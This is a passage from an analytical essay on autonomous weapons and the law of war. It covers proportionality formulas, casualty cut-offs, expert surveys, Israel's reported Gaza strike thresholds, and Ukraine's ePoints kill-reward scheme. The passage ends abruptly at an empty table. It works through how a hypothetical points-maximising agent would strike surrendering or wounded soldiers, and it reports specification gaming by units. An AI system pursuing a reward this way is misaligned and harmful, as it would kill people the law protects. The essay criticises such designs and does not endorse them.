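This is a convincing reply to the claim that no autonomous weapon can ever comply. But the drone in the example is expected to kill every soldier in the building, and Wood accepts in a note that a weapon guaranteed to kill all enemy combatants would breach the ban on leaving no survivors. So the drone would need at least some ability to recognise people who are hors de combat.

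The example also depends on a particular place and a short time. Suppose a headquarters instead sends a drone over a stretch of road for six hours to destroy military lorries, and it strikes two an hour. The officer who launches it has studied the traffic and expects 5% of the lorries that match the signature to be civilian. Over 12 strikes, that comes to 0.6 civilian lorries on average. After three hours, shelling begins in a nearby town and families flee in surplus lorries, which raises the civilian share to 60%. The expected number is then

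6 × 0.05 + 6 × 0.60 = 3.9

This is more than six times what the officer accepted. With a three-hour limit, the figure would have been 0.3. Wood concedes that a weapon without limits on time and area could pose grave risks, and that a system must be predictable enough for its particular mission. For the road, his argument depends almost entirely on those limits.

Even a shorter patrol would differ from the attack on the command centre, because the secretaries there die inside a military objective, while a family on the road may be kilometres from any soldier when the missile hits their lorry and nothing else. If the drone makes no choices, as Wood insists, then the officer must have directed the attack at a specific military objective when she launched it, but at that point she had only a category of target.

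Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides the duty to verify targets into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal character and establishing which individual person or object it is. He argues that because the duty concerns the actual person or object attacked, nobody can fully meet it when activating a weapon that has yet to find its target. The ICRC disagrees, holding that the user must complete verification before launch.

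The patrol is hard to justify on either view. If verification must continue after launch, the drone can single out a lorry, but its only evidence of the lorry's use is what its sensors detect. If verification must be complete before launch, the officer must already know that every matching lorry on that road will be military for the next six hours. She might know that about a road that the enemy army has closed to civilians, but not about one that farmers use.

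Wood's reasoning favours whichever available weapon is likely to harm the fewest civilians. If the only other way to stop the supplies is to shell the road, the autonomous patrol may well be the better choice, even with its errors. If the headquarters has a piloted drone that can follow a lorry and check what it is carrying, the same reasoning would require the officer to send that instead.

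## Proportionality, a judgement without an agreed right answer

When Wood compared the bomb and the drone, he assumed that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate in an attack on the enemy command centre. He did not have to defend that figure, because his point was that the drone would kill fewer civilians than the bomb. But an officer who has only the bomb needs to know how many deaths the law allows, and so does anyone who trains a machine to decide. There was a correct answer to what lay under the canvas of the farmer's lorry, but two officers who agree on every fact about the command centre can still disagree about whether twenty deaths would be too many.

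### The terms of the rule

The rule prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, conclude from state practice that it binds the parties to civil wars as well as to wars between states. *Proportionality*, a summary by the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, points out that the rule applies only if the target itself is lawful. According to the ICRC, the attacker must also have taken all feasible precautions, so an attack expected to kill one civilian can be unlawful if waiting an hour would have avoided the death without reducing the military advantage.

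Expected harm includes deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects. In a research paper for the London institute Chatham House, Gillard (2018) asks whether the attack would cause the harm and whether the attacker could reasonably have expected it. If a missile cuts the power to a hospital, patients on ventilators who die that night clearly count. It is less clear whether to count someone who dies the next winter because the hospital never fully reopened. Lawyers also disagree about whether wounded enemy soldiers near the target belong in the calculation.

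The words "concrete and direct" limit which military advantages an attacker may weigh against the expected civilian harm. Lawyers generally read them as excluding gains that are barely perceptible or would appear only in the long term, such as a hoped-for drop in enemy morale. Several states have declared that they count the advantage expected from an attack as a whole. A raid on a nearly empty depot may therefore offer a large advantage if it draws enemy troops away from a landing fifty kilometres down the coast.

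The treaty does not define "excessive". *The principle of proportionality*, by the Swedish organisation Diakonia, calls proportionality one of the hardest rules to apply because it balances "two factors with little relevance to each other". The usual standard is what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. Broude and Levy's *Outcome Bias and Expertise* (2019) explains that investigators who judge an attack later may use only that information. An attack may therefore have been unlawful even if it killed nobody, or lawful even if it killed thirty people whom nobody could have expected to be there.

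Criminal law sets a higher threshold. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, the expected harm must be "clearly excessive", according to the legal magazine JUSTICE. An attack can therefore break the proportionality rule without being a war crime.

### Estimating harm and judging advantage

Armed forces predict harm using a routine called collateral damage estimation. The American version is in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction that also governs lists of places forces must not attack. Roughly, planners work out how far a weapon's blast and fragments would reach and mark the civilian buildings inside that area. They then check whether a smaller bomb, a different fuse or another direction of approach would spare some of them. For buildings still within reach, they estimate the number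 of people inside from the type of building and the time of day.

Suppose a bomb would reach a bakery and four flats. The planners assume that each flat holds three people at night and one by day, and that the bakery is empty at night and holds six people by day. If everyone within reach died, they would expect 12 deaths at night and 10 by day. A smaller bomb that reached only two of the flats would lower the estimate to 6 at night and 2 by day.

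Such an estimate can be badly wrong, for instance if refugees have moved into the flats. But people can sometimes count the dead afterwards and compare the count with the estimate. Defense Daily, an American trade publication, described how this could correct the method, which would give commanders more freedom to attack if planners consistently predict too many deaths, and protect civilians if they predict too few.

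Nobody can check an estimate of military advantage in this way, because the advantage of an attack is the difference between how the fighting would go with it and without it, and only one of the two happens.

Proportionality also depends on facts far from the target. The military value of destroying the bridge in the commander's order, for example, could change within days. On Monday, an enemy reserve brigade is due to cross it the next morning, so destroying it might save the front. By Wednesday the brigade has crossed and the bridge hardly matters. On Thursday the commander decides to counter-attack over it, so destroying it would hurt her own side. A drone overhead would record the same bridge on all three days. To judge the advantage, an attacker needs the plan, the timetable and the intelligence about the reserve brigade, and a headquarters has good reason not to load all of that into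 a weapon the enemy might capture.

### Writing the rule as a formula

To train or program a machine to apply the rule, a developer needs something like this:

attack only if H ≤ k × A

H is the expected civilian harm, A is the anticipated military advantage, and k is the amount of harm that one unit of advantage can justify. A collateral damage estimate can supply H if the developer counts only deaths or decides how many injuries and ruined houses equal one death. A and k are much harder to estimate.

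A could be measured in enemy fighters killed, which would make k a ratio of civilians to fighters. In December 2023 the Israeli military spokesman Jonathan Conricus called a ratio of two dead civilians for each dead Hamas fighter "tremendously positive". JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) cites the remark and acknowledges that he may have been referring to the war as a whole. A campaign's average cannot show whether any single strike was lawful, because a campaign with a ratio of two could include a strike that killed forty civilians and one sentry. Counting fighters also gives an army cook the same value as the officer who aims the rockets.

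Another possible unit for military advantage is lives saved. The Israeli law professor Mordechai Kremnitzer suggests using it wherever possible, in a response printed with Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime*. He thinks people would find it easier to decide if they were comparing lives with lives, though he admits that predicting one's own losses is difficult. The developer would also have to decide whether a soldier's life counts for as much as a civilian's. For an attack that captures a hill, the number of lives saved depends on what the army does with the hill afterwards.

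The staff could instead score each target's advantage from 0 to 100. Then k is a number of deaths per point, which is meaningful only if everyone scores in the same way. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) shows how weakly such a score can be related to the battle. The paper describes a simulated team of people and AI that had to suppress an air-defence network without bombing it, while limiting failures of civilian fibre-optic lines. In the model, military advantage depended partly on how much authority the team had delegated, and in one phase it fell sharply below zero for that reason. The simulation could run with this definition, but lawyers would not recognise it as the advantage the rule refers to.

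Even with an agreed unit, somebody has to choose k. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be, this coefficient," Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, a professor of public policy, says in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*. The treaty does not provide a value, and a court ruling on one attack would not set one for others. Whoever enters a value in the software decides for every weapon that runs it. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on moral responsibility in teams of people and AI, notes that such parameters can make killing civilians as a side effect more acceptable or less. A constant k also implies that twice the advantage always justifies twice the deaths, which the law does not state.

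### A ceiling of ten deaths

A developer who cannot measure A might drop it and set a fixed ceiling, so that the weapon may attack if it expects to kill no more than 10 civilians. Consider two strikes:

- A strike on a guard post that the enemy has almost abandoned would probably kill 8 civilians. It would gain next to nothing.
- A strike on the artillery that has kept a town under siege for months would probably kill 12 civilians. It would end the siege.

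The ceiling permits the strike on the guard post and blocks the strike on the artillery. Most people would want the reverse, but changing the number cannot produce it, because any ceiling that permits the 12 deaths from the artillery strike also permits the 8 from the guard post strike. The strikes differ in military advantage, which is not part of the ceiling.

It also doesn't account for the total deaths across many strikes. Thirty attacks on guard posts, each expected to kill 8 people, would pass individually but together kill about 240. And it treats a strike that will almost certainly kill 8 people the same as one with a 10% chance of killing 80, because the expected number of deaths is 8 in both cases.

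Putting A back into the formula gives the two strikes different limits. Let k be 0.2 deaths per point, and suppose an officer gives the guard post 5 points and the artillery 70. The limits are then 1 death and 14 deaths, so the formula blocks the first attack and permits the second. But if a more cautious officer gives the artillery 55 points, its limit falls to 11, the second attack is blocked too, and the siege continues. Officers still have to make the judgement when they assign the points.

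### What casualty thresholds were for

Armies have used ceilings much like this one, but usually to determine who may approve a strike. American forces called theirs the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. A headquarters sets the number in advance. If it is 5, the officer running the operation can approve a strike expected to cause 3 deaths, but has to refer one expected to cause 8 to a more senior commander. Either way, a person is still supposed to judge whether the deaths would be excessive for that target.

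The estimates behind these cut-offs also have a modest role. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a set of American briefing slides, presents estimation as part of a longer process of choosing and approving targets. The French forces' doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), describes its method as "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework".

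Defense Daily reported that numerical cut-offs became common in the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. The process was supposed to consider the population density around a target, the target's value and what stood next to it. The Pentagon removed the cut-offs from its doctrine in 2018, a change that attracted little notice. Officials and campaigners later discussed whether to restore them or use some measure without numbers.

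Below the cut-off, an officer may decide whether to attack, and above it, the officer must ask a general. An autonomous weapon with nobody to consult would attack whenever the number was below the cut-off and hold back whenever it was above, so the general would never hear about the siege.

### How far experts agree

If nobody can derive k from the law, a developer might try to infer it from the answers of experts in law and war. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such experts agree. Its respondents were 289 academics in 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. About 70% of the academics considered themselves qualified to sit on an official inquiry.

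Each participant read about two attacks in a war, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a relatively small air base. The descriptions made clear that no less deadly way of gaining the same advantage existed, so participants had only to judge whether the deaths were excessive. Those who accepted the target as legitimate could choose among four answers:

- The attack is permissible only if it endangers no civilians at all.
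- It is permissible at almost any cost in civilian lives.
- It is permissible up to a certain number of deaths, which the participant filled in.
- The participant has no reasoned answer.

The 2019 report by Statman and colleagues gives the numbers that people filled in. The range in brackets covers the middle half of the answers.

| Group | Headquarters, median | Air base, median |
| --- | --- | --- |
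| Academics | 125 (50 to 500) | 50 (15 to 100) |
| Officers | 50 (30 to 200) | 50 (20 to 100) |
| Public | 47.5 (10 to 100) | 40 (12 to 100) |

For the headquarters, a quarter of the academics would accept no more than 50 deaths, and another quarter would accept 500 or more. As a practical test of agreement, the researchers divided the width of the middle half of each group's answers by the median and checked whether the ratio was 1 or less. No group passed for either target. For the headquarters, academics from outside the United States came closest, with a ratio of 1.15, while American officers had a ratio of 5.43. American academics and officers tended to name higher numbers than the others and disagreed more among themselves. An academic's discipline and an officer's combat experience made no real difference to the answers.

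The experts did better in other respects. They mostly avoided the two extreme answers, while about half the public chose one of them and the rest gave a number. When the researchers compared each person's two answers, academics and officers on average accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as the rule requires. Some versions of the question first mentioned an attack that would kill 30 civilians. This arbitrary figure shifted the answers of the academics and the public, but the researchers found no such effect among the officers.

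The table's figures for the headquarters come from only 66 academics and 99 officers, fewer than the totals suggest. The scenarios were also brief. Three specialists in military law had made a similar complaint about an earlier survey by the political scientist Janina Dill, and in her reply in Just Security she accepted that real judgements often depend on context. Kremnitzer thinks participants disagreed partly because they had different ideas of how much the attacks would gain. Each answer is k × A, so two people who name 50 and 500 may have the same k but imagine very different headquarters. The experiment cannot separate differences in k from differences in A, and a developer who collected only yes-or-no verdicts on strikes would have the same problem.

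Amichai Cohen, a professor of international law, objects that the study looked for something the rule was never meant to provide. In his response to the report, he describes a view on which states deliberately left "excessive" vague and the rule protects civilians mainly by imposing duties of care. These require commanders to take precautions, leave the decision to whoever knows most about the likely effects, and investigate afterwards. He writes that the few international convictions for disproportionate attacks all involved missing precautions, and that no court has convicted anyone merely because the number of deaths was excessive. This makes the lack of an agreed number less alarming for armies but more of a problem for developers, because it implies that an approved strike was lawful partly because of what people did before and after it, which a recording of the target would not include.

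Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with new experts. A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, accepts that experts disagree and doubts that they can offer practical guidance on such cases. It turns to virtue ethics, which judges an act by what a person of good character would do, not by a formula. An earlier experiment, *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, asked 331 lawyers and legal academics about targeted killings. Legally relevant facts did affect their judgements, which fits the later finding that experts understand the rule but differ over how to apply it.

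### Whose judgement a label records

Suppose a developer asks people to label a proposed strike on the headquarters that would probably kill 100 civilians. Judging by their medians, at least half of the academics who named a number would permit it, and at least half of the officers would not. A network trained on the academics' labels would tend to approve the strike, while one trained on the officers' labels would tend to reject it. Neither group has misread the scene, so better cameras and more careful labellers would not remove the difference.

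The scores would also mean something different. When the software at the bridge gave a camouflaged tank a score of 0.70, a closer look could have settled the matter. A score of 0.70 for "proportionate" would mean roughly that 70% of the people in the sample approved of strikes like this one, and a closer look would not bring it to 0 or 1.

Even with the same labellers, the choice of which error to minimise in training can greatly change the result. Suppose developers train a network on the officers' answers to predict the highest acceptable number of deaths. If training minimises the squared error, the network does best by predicting the mean, which was 11,448 deaths for the headquarters and 30,888 for the small air base because a few officers gave gigantic numbers. If it minimises the absolute error, the network does best by predicting the median, which was 50 for both targets. Any competent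 engineer would notice the 30,888 and throw out the extreme answers, but would then be deciding which officers' views on killing civilians count as errors.

The sample can also change over time. *Violent, Vicious, and Fast* (Modirzadeh, 2025) examines how some American military lawyers are developing a version of the law of armed conflict for large-scale war against an equal opponent such as China. If they succeed, officers trained in that version may label a strike differently from colleagues who learned the law for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, even though the treaties are the same.

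Large language models have been trained on a great deal of text about the proportionality rule and can state it. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about American military law and ethics, and the best model answered about 95% correctly. One question describes a target with a "significant" military advantage and 15 likely civilian casualties. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. The models did not have to judge whether 15 casualties would be excessive, and a question about that could not have had an answer key.

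When models have to choose targets, they differ. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with three now outdated models and assigned a civilian casualty value to the attacks they could choose. The average value was 28.4 for LLaMA-3.1 and 17.6 for Gemini-2.5. Across the models, it rose from 16.5 in the early turns of a crisis to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall does not claim to know the correct values, since he thinks such decisions rarely have a single right answer. He concludes that an army that picks one of these models is also choosing how much legal and moral risk it accepts. An army that picks a group of labellers makes the same choice, though it may be less likely to notice.

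### Reported thresholds in Gaza

The best-documented recent case of an army changing how many civilian deaths it would risk is Israel's in October 2023. The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials in Israel for its investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., 2024). It reported that at 1 p.m. on 7 October, within hours of the Hamas attack, Israel's military leadership gave mid-ranking officers wide authority to strike targets in Gaza. This covered many kinds of military target where up to 20 civilians might die, according to Reuters' summary of the investigation, *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*.

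Common Dreams, an American news site, relayed further figures from the same investigation. Targets under this order included thousands of junior fighters and minor military sites that earlier campaigns had not concentrated on. For some attacks on senior Hamas leaders, officers had authority to kill more than 100 civilians. An order of 8 October allowed strikes to endanger a total of up to 500 civilians a day.

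The investigation also questioned the estimates of harm. JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7, fueling high death toll* mentions strikes based on less intelligence than in the past and contested methods for assessing the risk to civilians. Nukta's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* refers to a "crude statistical model". If an estimate is too low, a limit of 20 permits strikes that will kill more than 20 people.

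The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October. It maintained that its forces had fought lawfully throughout, according to Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*, and Ynet reported that it denied the allegations. Officers could in principle have refused any strike below the limit of 20 as disproportionate, but how often they did so is not public. Airwars, a monitoring group, recorded 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, according to *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. This suggests that officers did use the higher limits, but it does not show what advantage they expected from each strike.

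The reported limits replaced k × A with a short table that allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for a junior fighter and sometimes more than 100 for a senior leader. A defender could argue that A had gone up, because after the massacre Israel had stronger reasons to destroy Hamas quickly. A critic could answer that a junior fighter was no more dangerous on the evening of 7 October than he had been the week before, so the army had raised k. The reported limits are consistent with both accounts. If one network were trained on strikes that the army's officers approved in September 2023 and another on those they approved that October, the two could learn very different limits, even though the law was the same.

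### The case for using numbers anyway

Commanders already use numbers, so it may seem unfair to fault a machine for doing the same. Numbers also have advantages. An officer who is exhausted or has just lost friends may accept more deaths than he would have the day before, while software with a fixed k treats identical inputs identically. A written limit also gives lawyers, allies and voters something definite to challenge. The order of 7 October, for example, would have been much harder to challenge if it had only told officers to be reasonable.

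This reply does show that numbers belong in the process. Estimates of harm make it harder for a commander to ignore the people in the flats, and cut-offs send riskier strikes to more senior officers. But a machine can be consistently wrong, and a mistaken value of k copied into a thousand weapons would cause the same error in all of them. HCSS's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note on AI that supports military decisions, warns against translating complex legal judgements into numerical thresholds. Commanders can also depart from their own numbers when they learn something new, but the software would need a value of A to do that.

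Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan note that experts do agree at the extremes, where the expected deaths are very few or very many compared with the gain. They suggest that the treaty's drafters may have had only such cases in mind when they chose the word "excessive". A limit well above what most experts would accept for a type of target could therefore help restrain strikes, provided that staying below it never counts as approval. With a ceiling of 10, the strike on the besieging artillery would be referred to someone senior enough to allow it, and the strike on the guard post would still need an officer to decide that it was worth eight lives.

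## Ukraine's points for kills and captures as a written combat objective

Since August 2024, Ukraine's government has awarded military units points for the Russian soldiers and equipment they hit, under a scheme called Army of Drones Bonus, or ePoints. The units spend the points on new drones. The scheme's point values apply across the whole front, whereas an officer who gives a guard post 5 points and the artillery 70 is scoring two attacks in one battle.

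Ukraine awards these points to people, who take orders, can face trial for war crimes, and can spare someone however many points killing him would earn. There is no public evidence that anyone has trained an autonomous weapon to collect the points. But the points list is a combat objective written in numbers, so one can work out what an agent would do if it cared only about the points.

### From a strike video to a new drone

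Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes the process in *How the military can obtain equipment through DOT-Chain Defence*. A unit uploads video and photographs of a strike to Delta, the system Ukrainian forces use to share information about the battlefield. After reviewers verify the strike, the unit receives points in its account on Brave1 Market, an online catalogue of Ukrainian-made drones, ground robots and jamming equipment. The unit places an order, the defence procurement agency handles the paperwork, and the manufacturer delivers in ten days on average. These orders supplement the army's central supplies.

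Pilots normally need two recordings to earn points, one from the attacking drone as it approaches and one from a second drone that shows the result. Shevko (2025), in *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified*, reports that teams from the digital ministry and the state communications service check the recordings. Strikes often earn nothing because the attacking drone's picture fails before impact or the second drone is in use elsewhere. In the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, analysts in an unmarked Kyiv office describe sorting thousands of strikes a day into "hit" and "destroyed", which earn different numbers of points.

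The best-known point values come from a New York Times article, which DT Next published in India as *Gamifying the war* and which LaPresse (2025) dates to 31 October 2025. Units earned 8 points for wounding a Russian soldier, 12 for killing him, and 120 for capturing him alive with the help of a drone. They earned 20 points for damaging a tank and 40 for destroying one. They could exchange 1.3 points for a basic attack drone, 4.5 for one with a thermal camera, and 43 for a large Vampire bomber. One brigade earned more than 25,000 points in a month and exchanged them for 600 Vampires.

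A battalion commander told ArmyInform that individual drone operators also regularly receive money for destroyed equipment (*There are rewards in E-Points and monetary ones*, 2026).

The government has changed the list several times:

| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| August 2024 | The scheme begins, with 2 points for killing a soldier |
| October 2024 | A kill rises to 6 points |
| May or September 2025 | A kill rises to 12 points |
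| March 2026 | Snipers, army aviation and mobile air-defence teams can earn points, and new ways of using unmanned systems earn extra |
| April 2026 | Killing a drone operator earns twice as much as killing an infantryman |
| December 2026 | Hitting a jet-powered drone earns five times as much as hitting an ordinary Shahed |

The sources disagree about when in 2025 the reward for a kill rose from 6 to 12 points. Firstpost's *How Ukraine rewards troops engaged in war* (2025), which relays the Times, dates the rise to May, and Shevko already mentioned 12 points in early June. But Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program*, on a government website, dates a doubling to September. If both doublings had happened, a kill would have been worth 24 points by October, when the Times still gave 12. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announced the March additions in *Updated e-Points system*, and Laichter's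 *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (2026) covers later changes. The current values are secret, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game*, so the calculations below use those of October 2025.

### Do the points change what units do?

Mykhailo Fedorov, who devised the scheme as digital minister and later ran the defence ministry until July 2026, told the BBC that when the values change, "we can see how motivation changes". The clearest evidence of this comes from the scheme's first months, when drone teams earned very few points for killing an infantryman. Shevko reports that some teams chased armoured carriers while Russian infantry came dangerously close. The army's leadership responded by raising the value of infantry.

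The later evidence is weaker. In The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits* (2026), Fedorov says the extra points for soldiers "paid off", and reports more than 35,300 Russians killed or seriously wounded in March 2026. But Russia had also pulled its vehicles back and begun attacking with small groups on foot, so pilots had more infantry and less armour to shoot at, regardless of the points.

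A soldier complained to the BBC that units deliberately attack vehicles that are already disabled to earn more points. This is specification gaming by people, similar to the simulated drone that kept hitting burnt-out wrecks. Shevko also heard of units that withheld intelligence from their neighbours or moved drones away from quiet sectors. In *Gamified War in Ukraine*, the critic Al-Majdalani (2026) connects such behaviour with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands a drone regiment, instead blames a minority of selfish commanders. Both explanations can be true, because the points give selfish commanders a reason to act this way. The conduct of his more conscientious colleagues also shows how much the scheme relies on motives for which it awards no points.

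### When a capture pays

Suppose a pilot has found a Russian soldier and is certain of being able to kill him. She could try to capture him instead, with a chance p of success. If a failed capture earns nothing, trying is worth 120p points on average, compared with 12 for the kill. The attempt therefore pays when

p > 12 / 120 = 0.10

The points create an unusually strong incentive to take prisoners. An agent that maximized only points would attempt a capture whenever its chance of success was above 10%.

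The 10% figure assumes that a capture takes no longer than a strike and puts no more equipment at risk. Let c be the price of the drone that a strike would use up, d the points the crew could have earned elsewhere in the extra time, and r the expected value of equipment lost in the attempt. The condition becomes

p > (12 − c + d + r) / 120

If c is 1.3 points, the price of a basic attack drone, the result depends on d and r. If the attempt takes the crew two extra hours, in which they would otherwise have earned 12 points, d is 12. If it also carries a 20% risk of losing a 43-point Vampire, r is 8.6. With these values, the attempt is worthwhile in points only if its chance of success exceeds 26%.

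Captures can take far longer than that. In July 2026, 24 Канал's *Підлетіли до позицій і наказали скласти зброю* (2026) reported that a Ukrainian regiment had spent two days using a drone with a loudspeaker to persuade three Russians to surrender, and that the men then followed the drone to Ukrainian lines. At the 2025 values, three prisoners would earn 360 points and three dead soldiers 36. Suppose the crew could instead have killed the three men and earned another 150 points in those two days, and that a capture attempt would have caught either all three or none. The attempt would then have earned more points on average only if its chance of success was above 52%.

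The threshold is lower if the pilot can still kill a soldier who refuses to surrender, because a failed attempt then loses little except time. The list also leaves out the danger to the Ukrainians who have to collect the prisoner, so a commander may sensibly refuse to attempt a capture even when it has the higher expected score.

The BBC says a prisoner is worth so many points because he can be used in future exchanges. The 120 points therefore reflect what Ukraine can get for him, and the government could lower the figure if exchanges stopped, even though the law on surrender would stay the same. If the figure fell to 12, an agent that only maximized points would never choose an uncertain capture over a certain kill.

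### A surrender nobody can collect

A soldier may also surrender where no one can reach him. The Washington Post describes a no-man's-land 18 to 24 miles wide (about 30 to 40 kilometres), so this may not be rare. A drone might lead him out, but if the route is mined or Russian drones are watching it, p is close to zero.

Under the reported values, killing such a man earns 12 points if the reviewers accept the video, and leaving him alone earns none. He has the same legal protection as a man who surrenders beside a Ukrainian trench, but sparing a man earns points only when someone can take him prisoner.

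Reviewers could refuse to award points for strikes on people who are surrendering, but that would not remove the incentive unless they caught nearly all of them. Each strike uses up a drone worth 1.3 points and earns 12 if the video is accepted, so it gains points on average if more than about 11% of such videos get through (1.3/12 = 0.108). Human pilots also have to consider prosecution and their own consciences. An agent that counted only points would need a penalty for the unlawful strike, and none of the reported values is negative.

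### The four points between wounding and killing

Awarding more points for a destroyed tank than for a damaged one makes sense, because the enemy can repair a damaged tank and send it back. The list similarly awards 8 points for wounding a soldier and 12 for killing one. Suppose a first strike has wounded a soldier and the unit is sure of its 8 points. If reviewers would raise the award to 12 if a second strike killed him, an agent maximizing only points would send another 1.3-point drone whenever its chance of killing him exceeded 33%.

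That second strike may be lawful if the soldier can still fight, but deliberately killing him once he is hors de combat is a war crime. The strike earns the same 4 additional points in both cases.

Public sources don't settle whether the scheme awards points for such strikes. The rules are in a resolution of Ukraine's Cabinet, according to Focus' *Уп'ятеро більше мотивації*, but the ministry's summaries and the press reports don't cover how reviewers treat a second strike on a wounded man. Some units hit disabled vehicles again, which suggests they expect points for second strikes on equipment. However, Fedorov's more recent statements put "eliminated or seriously wounded" soldiers in one category. If the two now earn the same points, nobody gains any by killing a man who is already badly wounded, though the shared category may only be a convenient way to report totals.

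Oleksandr Karpiuk, an officer and drone pilot, complained to Shevko that the scheme gave too few points for air-defence systems and instead rewarded hitting "the guy on crutches shifting between trenches". He meant that attacking such a man was a poor use of a drone, and he was not describing a particular strike. But a man on crutches might well be hors de combat, and the list has no separate entry for him.

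### A video of raised hands

In May 2026 The Washington Post described a video that the Spartan Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard had submitted to the scheme in April. An attack drone dives at a Russian soldier in a field, who notices it only when it has almost reached him. He throws his hands above his head and starts to run, and then the picture cuts out. In a second video, from a surveillance drone, his body lies motionless and the camera zooms in on his face. The newspaper could not independently verify the videos. It estimated that the soldier was worth 12 points, but did not report whether the reviewers awarded them.

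The officials it quotes defend the scheme in general, but their quoted remarks don't address the raised hands. Andrii Hrytseniuk, head of the government agency Brave1, says that "the more you destroy, the more you receive" and attributes the focus on soldiers to Russia's change of tactics.

Nobody can tell from the description alone whether the strike was unlawful. The soldier may have been surrendering or flinching from the drone, and the pilot may have had two seconds to turn away or a fifth of a second. A review of the full footage might establish the timing, but awarding the points requires only that the drone killed a Russian soldier.

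Two American military lawyers, Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski, argued in the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025) that the scheme can encourage lawful conduct. Units must film their attacks to earn points, and the footage may later serve as evidence against them. Bird and Lukomski presume that only lawful strikes earn points, but they accept that units might withhold questionable footage, or attack on weak intelligence to earn more.

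The Spartan Brigade's video partly supports them, since without the scheme there might be no record of the man's last seconds. But the brigade chose to submit it. It may have considered the strike lawful, or it may have expected the reviewers to look only for a body, in which case the camera had no deterrent effect.

### Older ways of counting kills

During the Vietnam War, American commanders measured progress by the number of enemy dead. Officers under pressure to report high numbers inflated them, and units sometimes counted dead civilians as enemy fighters. Ukraine's demand for two videos makes it much harder to invent a kill. Ukraine also awards far more points for a prisoner than for a corpse, whereas a body count gives a soldier no credit for taking someone alive. But neither a body count nor a video of a body records what the person was doing before he died unless someone checks.

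Rewards for filmed kills are older still. Reason's *Ukraine Turns Real-Life Kills into Video Game Thrills for Drone Pilots* cites a June 1942 order by Stalin that paid Soviet fighter pilots 2,000 roubles for a bomber, 1,500 for a transport plane and 1,000 for a fighter, with photographs among the accepted proof. Those payments were for aircraft, so a pilot could earn nothing more by shooting the crew as they parachuted down. Ukraine's list awards points for killing or capturing a person, so the reward and the legal protection apply to the same person.

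### Strike videos as training data

Censor.NET's *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (April 2026) reports that verified strike videos also form a dataset in Delta that Ukraine and its partners use to train AI models and to build systems for processing battlefield data. It does not specify the models. They could be tools that help analysts sort footage or software that recognises targets for a drone, and neither would have to learn the points.

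The dataset is very large. The same report counts more than 151,200 targets hit in March 2026, or nearly 4,900 a day. To award points for one of them, a reviewer needs to know only what the target was, whether the drone hit or destroyed it, and which unit was responsible. The labels may therefore omit whether a soldier had raised his hands, whether an earlier strike had left him unconscious, and who else was nearby.

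Like the strike footage of motorcycles, the archive leaves out people whom pilots recognised as protected and spared. Pilots told Shevko that strikes 10 or 15 kilometres behind Russian lines often go unconfirmed, so the archive probably contains too few of them.

Captures are the most valuable part of the archive for training a machine to recognise surrender, because the people who later took the prisoners into custody could confirm that they had meant to surrender. But the archive also includes soldiers who made the same gesture and died, under a different label. Suppose it contains 100 videos of men with raised hands. Eighty were close to Ukrainian lines and became prisoners, and 20 were far away and drones killed them. A network trained to predict the recorded outcome would learn that raised hands lead to capture near the lines and to death farther out. That would accurately describe what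 the pilots did, but a weapon that used it to choose targets would attack the surrendering soldiers who are hardest to collect.

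## Which signatures fail in a new theatre, and why that can be foreseen

Ukraine's strike videos come from a single war. They show the vehicles, clothing, fields and weather of that front, and the ways in which Russian soldiers surrender there. A weapon trained on them and sent to another continent would meet many differences, and its developers could list most of them before launch. They fall into four groups:

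- **Sensing conditions.** Snow, dust or a new viewing angle changes how the same object looks to the sensor.
- **Population.** The people and vehicles in the area differ from those in the training data.
- **Enemy adaptation.** The enemy learns which signature the weapon looks for and changes its behaviour.
- **Phase of the war.** An army collapses into mass surrender, or the fighting turns into an occupation.

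Each change breaks a correlation that the weapon relied on. The weapon may then attack someone or something it should have spared (wrongful attack), or ignore a lawful target that the commander wanted hit (wrongful restraint). Wrongful restraint rarely breaks the law, but it can lose a battle. An army that suffers from it is likely to lower the weapon's threshold or widen the signature, which increases wrongful attacks.

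| What changes | Correlation in training | What breaks it | Likely error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
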